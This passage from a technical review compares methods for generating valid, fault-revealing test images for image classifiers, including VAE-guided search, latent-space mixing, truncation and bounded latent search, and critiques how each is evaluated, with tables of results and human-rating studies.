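$$J(x) = J_{\text{DeepXplore}}(x) + \lambda\,R(x)$$

The weight λ sets how strongly the search favours images that the VAE can reconstruct. The program takes up to 30 gradient steps from each seed, stopping as soon as the networks disagree on an image whose reconstruction probability is above the threshold.

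With 200 seeds per network, adding the score produced 5.6 times as many valid tests on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. But the search succeeded for only about a fifth of the seeds.

The comparison favours the new method, because the same VAE guides the search and then decides which tests are valid. The search follows gradients to raise a network's score, as attacks on classifiers do, so it may find images that the VAE overrates. Dola and colleagues ran PixelCNN++ only on tests from the original generators. Running it on the new tests too would have been a useful independent check.

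### Mixing the codes of two images

Later generators try to avoid invalid images by making their changes in a latent space. Several use a vector-quantized VAE (VQ-VAE), which replaces each vector from the encoder with the nearest entry in a learned list (the codebook). The decoder therefore receives only entries it was trained on, though some combinations of them may still produce invalid images.

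Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2025), in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*, mix the code of an original image with the code of an image from another class:

$$z_{\text{test}} = (1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,z_{\text{other}}$$

Their program, ARGUS, replaces the mixed vectors with codebook entries and decodes them. Two further networks are trained against the VQ-VAE, as in a GAN, to make its images more realistic. For each dataset, they took ten original images and mixed each with 30,000 others. Each cell in the table gives the result for λ = 0.1 and then for λ = 0.3. Structural similarity compares a test image with its original and equals 1 when the two are identical.

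| Network | Misclassified tests | Different wrong labels per original | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 20.9% → 43.8% | 3.6 → 8.6 | 0.99 → 0.88 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 29.4% → 48.0% | 4.4 → 8.9 | 0.92 → 0.66 |
| ResNet-50, 50 ImageNet classes | 36.6% → 62.8% | 18.2 → 41.3 | 0.90 → 0.58 |

More mixing produces more failures and more kinds of failure, but it also makes the images look less like the originals. At λ = 0.3, nearly a third of the code comes from another class, so some of the classifier's new predictions may well be correct.

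Ten students rated the realism of 140 of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images relative to their originals, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). ARGUS's images averaged above 3 even at λ = 0.3, while images from four older generators mostly averaged below 2. The students didn't say whether the original labels still applied, so the study doesn't show what share of the tests were valid.

Duan and colleagues use the same kind of mixing in LATTE, the 2026 method that moves a seed's code towards "anchors" from other classes. They divide the path to each anchor into ten steps and take three by default, which corresponds to λ = 0.3. Of 10,000 tests on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, LATTE produced 4,802 failures, compared with 612 for SINVAD and 4,062 for Mimicry, another latent-space generator. LATTE's failures also covered the widest range of wrong labels.

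LATTE's evaluation measured how far tests drift from their seeds by comparing the features that DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, extracts from both. On MNIST, the average drift was 0.112 for LATTE, 0.135 for SINVAD and 0.159 for Mimicry. Taking five steps instead of three raised LATTE's drift to about 0.29, while the number of failures began to level off. Low drift makes a valid label more likely, but the evaluation doesn't measure validity directly either.

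The two sets of results are not independent evidence. For all four CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, LATTE's failure count has the same digits as ARGUS's error rate at λ = 0.3. For example, LATTE found 5,513 failures in 10,000 tests on VGG16, and ARGUS's error rate there was 55.13%. The experiments used different numbers of seeds and ImageNet classes, so it is implausible that the results match by chance. LATTE's count for LeNet-5 is also uncertain, since one table gives 2,875 and the text gives over 4,300 for the same setting.

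### Moving codes towards the average

Staying close to typical images should make tests more valid but less varied. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured both effects. They used StyleGAN2 instead of an autoencoder and applied truncation, which pulls each code w towards the average code w̄:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w)$$

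The code doesn't move at ψ = 1 and moves halfway to the average at ψ = 0.5. They then mixed each code with one from a rival class until the classifier's prediction changed. For each setting, they collected 25 failures that passed automatic similarity checks. Two people who didn't know the setting decided whether each image was a valid example of its source class.

The table shows how many of the 25 they accepted, followed by the average perceptual distance between accepted images. A larger distance means more varied tests. The adaptive version lowers ψ for each seed only as far as needed to get an acceptable image.

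| Truncation | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ψ = 1) | 11 (0.194) | 23 (0.240) | 13 (0.424) |
| ψ = 0.8 | 16 (0.215) | 25 (0.173) | 16 (0.400) |
| ψ = 0.6 | 20 (0.152) | 24 (0.166) | 17 (0.383) |
| ψ = 0.5 | 17 (0.143) | 25 (0.170) | 16 (0.338) |
| Adaptive | 15 (0.252) | 22 (0.214) | 13 (0.421) |

Without truncation, people rejected 14 of the 25 MNIST failures that had passed the automatic checks. Counting all 25 as classifier errors would overstate the number of valid failures by a factor of 2.3.

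At ψ = 0.6, the number of valid MNIST tests rose from 11 (44%) to 20 (80%), and diversity fell by about a fifth. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but ψ = 0.6 was the best of five levels, which weakens the evidence. On CIFAR-10, the rise from 13 to 17 valid tests could easily be due to chance. Mild truncation may not reduce diversity, since at ψ = 0.8 more of the MNIST tests were valid and the tests were more varied than with no truncation.

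Merabishvili and colleagues recommend the adaptive version for its efficiency. On MNIST it found 15 valid failures from 161 seeds, while a fixed ψ of 0.6 found 20 from 455. On CIFAR-10, however, the adaptive version found 13 from 255 seeds, and a fixed ψ of 0.5 found 16 from only 118. Their "fault rate" is the number of valid failures divided by the number of seeds, so it rises automatically with validity and isn't separate evidence that truncation exposes more weaknesses.

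The perceptual distance between a few accepted images also gives little information about what the tests leave out. When codes come from a standard normal distribution in 8 dimensions and ψ = 0.6, half of the truncated codes fall in a central region that holds less than 5% of ordinary codes. Truncated images can help find faults, but their failure rate is therefore a poor estimate of pmi.

### Searching a box around the average

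Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026), in *ATLAS-AL*, search a bounded part of a GAN's latent space for as wide a range of failures as possible. Their method, ATLAS, works on one pair of classes at a time, such as stingrays that the classifier should mistake for great white sharks:

1. Restrict the codes to a box around the average.
2. Decode some codes from the box and record how far the classifier's score for the wrong class exceeds its highest other score.
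3. Fit a statistical model that predicts this margin, with its uncertainty, for every other code in the box.
4. Correct the model with a second one that predicts its errors.
5. Test new codes, some near the predicted edge of the failure region and some inside it, then refit the model and repeat.

Each pair was allowed 650 runs of the classifier, and the results are averages over 20 pairs. The table gives the number of failures found, then a measure of how evenly the failures are spread, which is low when they form tight clusters. SignHunter is an existing attack that uses only the classifier's outputs.

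| Classifier | ATLAS | SignHunter | Random codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 174 (0.63) | 255 (0.27) | 1 (0.92) |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 203 (0.57) | 307 (0.24) | 11 (0.87) |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 115 (0.55) | 195 (0.26) | 15 (0.93) |

ATLAS finds fewer but more varied failures than SignHunter, and this variety can help diagnose why the classifier fails. In the stingray example, every image that ATLAS found showed open ocean, which suggests that the classifier relies on the background to recognize sharks.

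The box seems very small. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 generators take 32 random numbers, and the published distances between randomly drawn codes imply that the box extends about half a standard deviation on either side of the average. If the generator's inputs are standard normal, as is usual, a typical code in the box is 29% as long as an ordinary one. That is similar to truncation with ψ = 0.29, well below the lowest level Merabishvili and colleagues tried. Only about 5 in 10^14 ordinary codes would fall inside the box. The failures may be spread evenly within it, but they show almost nothing about the rest of the latent space.

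Gibson and colleagues judge the images informally and don't report what fraction are valid. They describe the MNIST and CIFAR-10 failures as mostly resembling the source class. For ImageNet, they look mainly for shared patterns, whether or not the images are realistic.

### People and automatic scores

Automatic scores are easy to compute, but they can differ greatly from human ratings. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people to rate images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Each person saw 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 images from one of six attacks, which change colours or use diffusion models and do not limit how much a pixel may change.

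Fazlija and colleagues also collected ratings from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and ranked the attacks on eight automatic measures of image quality. The last column shows each attack's total points from those rankings, out of a maximum of 40.

| Attack | Successful attacks | People's average rating | GPT-4o's average rating | Automatic quality points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.50 | 17 |
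| SemanticAdv | 14% | −1.06 | −0.91 | 21 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | −0.63 | 11 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | −1.51 | 21 |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | −1.41 | 19 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92% | −1.69 | −1.50 | 31 |

Real photographs averaged between 0.59 and 1.03, so people noticed the changes made by every attack. Natural Color Fool ranked first on the automatic measures, although people found it the least convincing. GPT-4o's ratings roughly matched people's for four attacks. However, it rated most AdvPP images as real, though a current model might do better.

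Part of the disagreement may come from sample size. The measures covered only successful attacks, which left about 2,700 images for Natural Color Fool and 240 for AdvPP. The Fréchet distance, one of these measures, tends to be larger for small samples, and it was 147 for Natural Color Fool and 1,865 for AdvPP. But measures that score one image at a time don't have this problem, and even the best of them, TOPIQ, rarely correlated above 0.3 with people's ratings.

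Fazlija and colleagues asked whether an image looked modified, but a robustness tester has more need to know whether it still shows the right class. A lizard with implausible red patches is obviously modified but still a lizard, while an image that looks natural can show the wrong class. Merabishvili and colleagues asked about the source class, which is closer to what a tester needs, though people who know the intended answer may be too generous. Asking them to name the object without a hint would be a stricter check.

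Instead of having people inspect every image, a tester could draw 100 of LATTE's 4,802 ResNet-18 failures at random and ask people to name what they see. If they gave the intended label for 70, the estimated valid share would be 70%, with a margin of about 9 percentage points, so roughly 2,900 to 3,800 of the failures would be genuine. To estimate a failure rate, the tester would also have to check a sample of the images that the classifier appeared to get right, because some of those may no longer show the original class.
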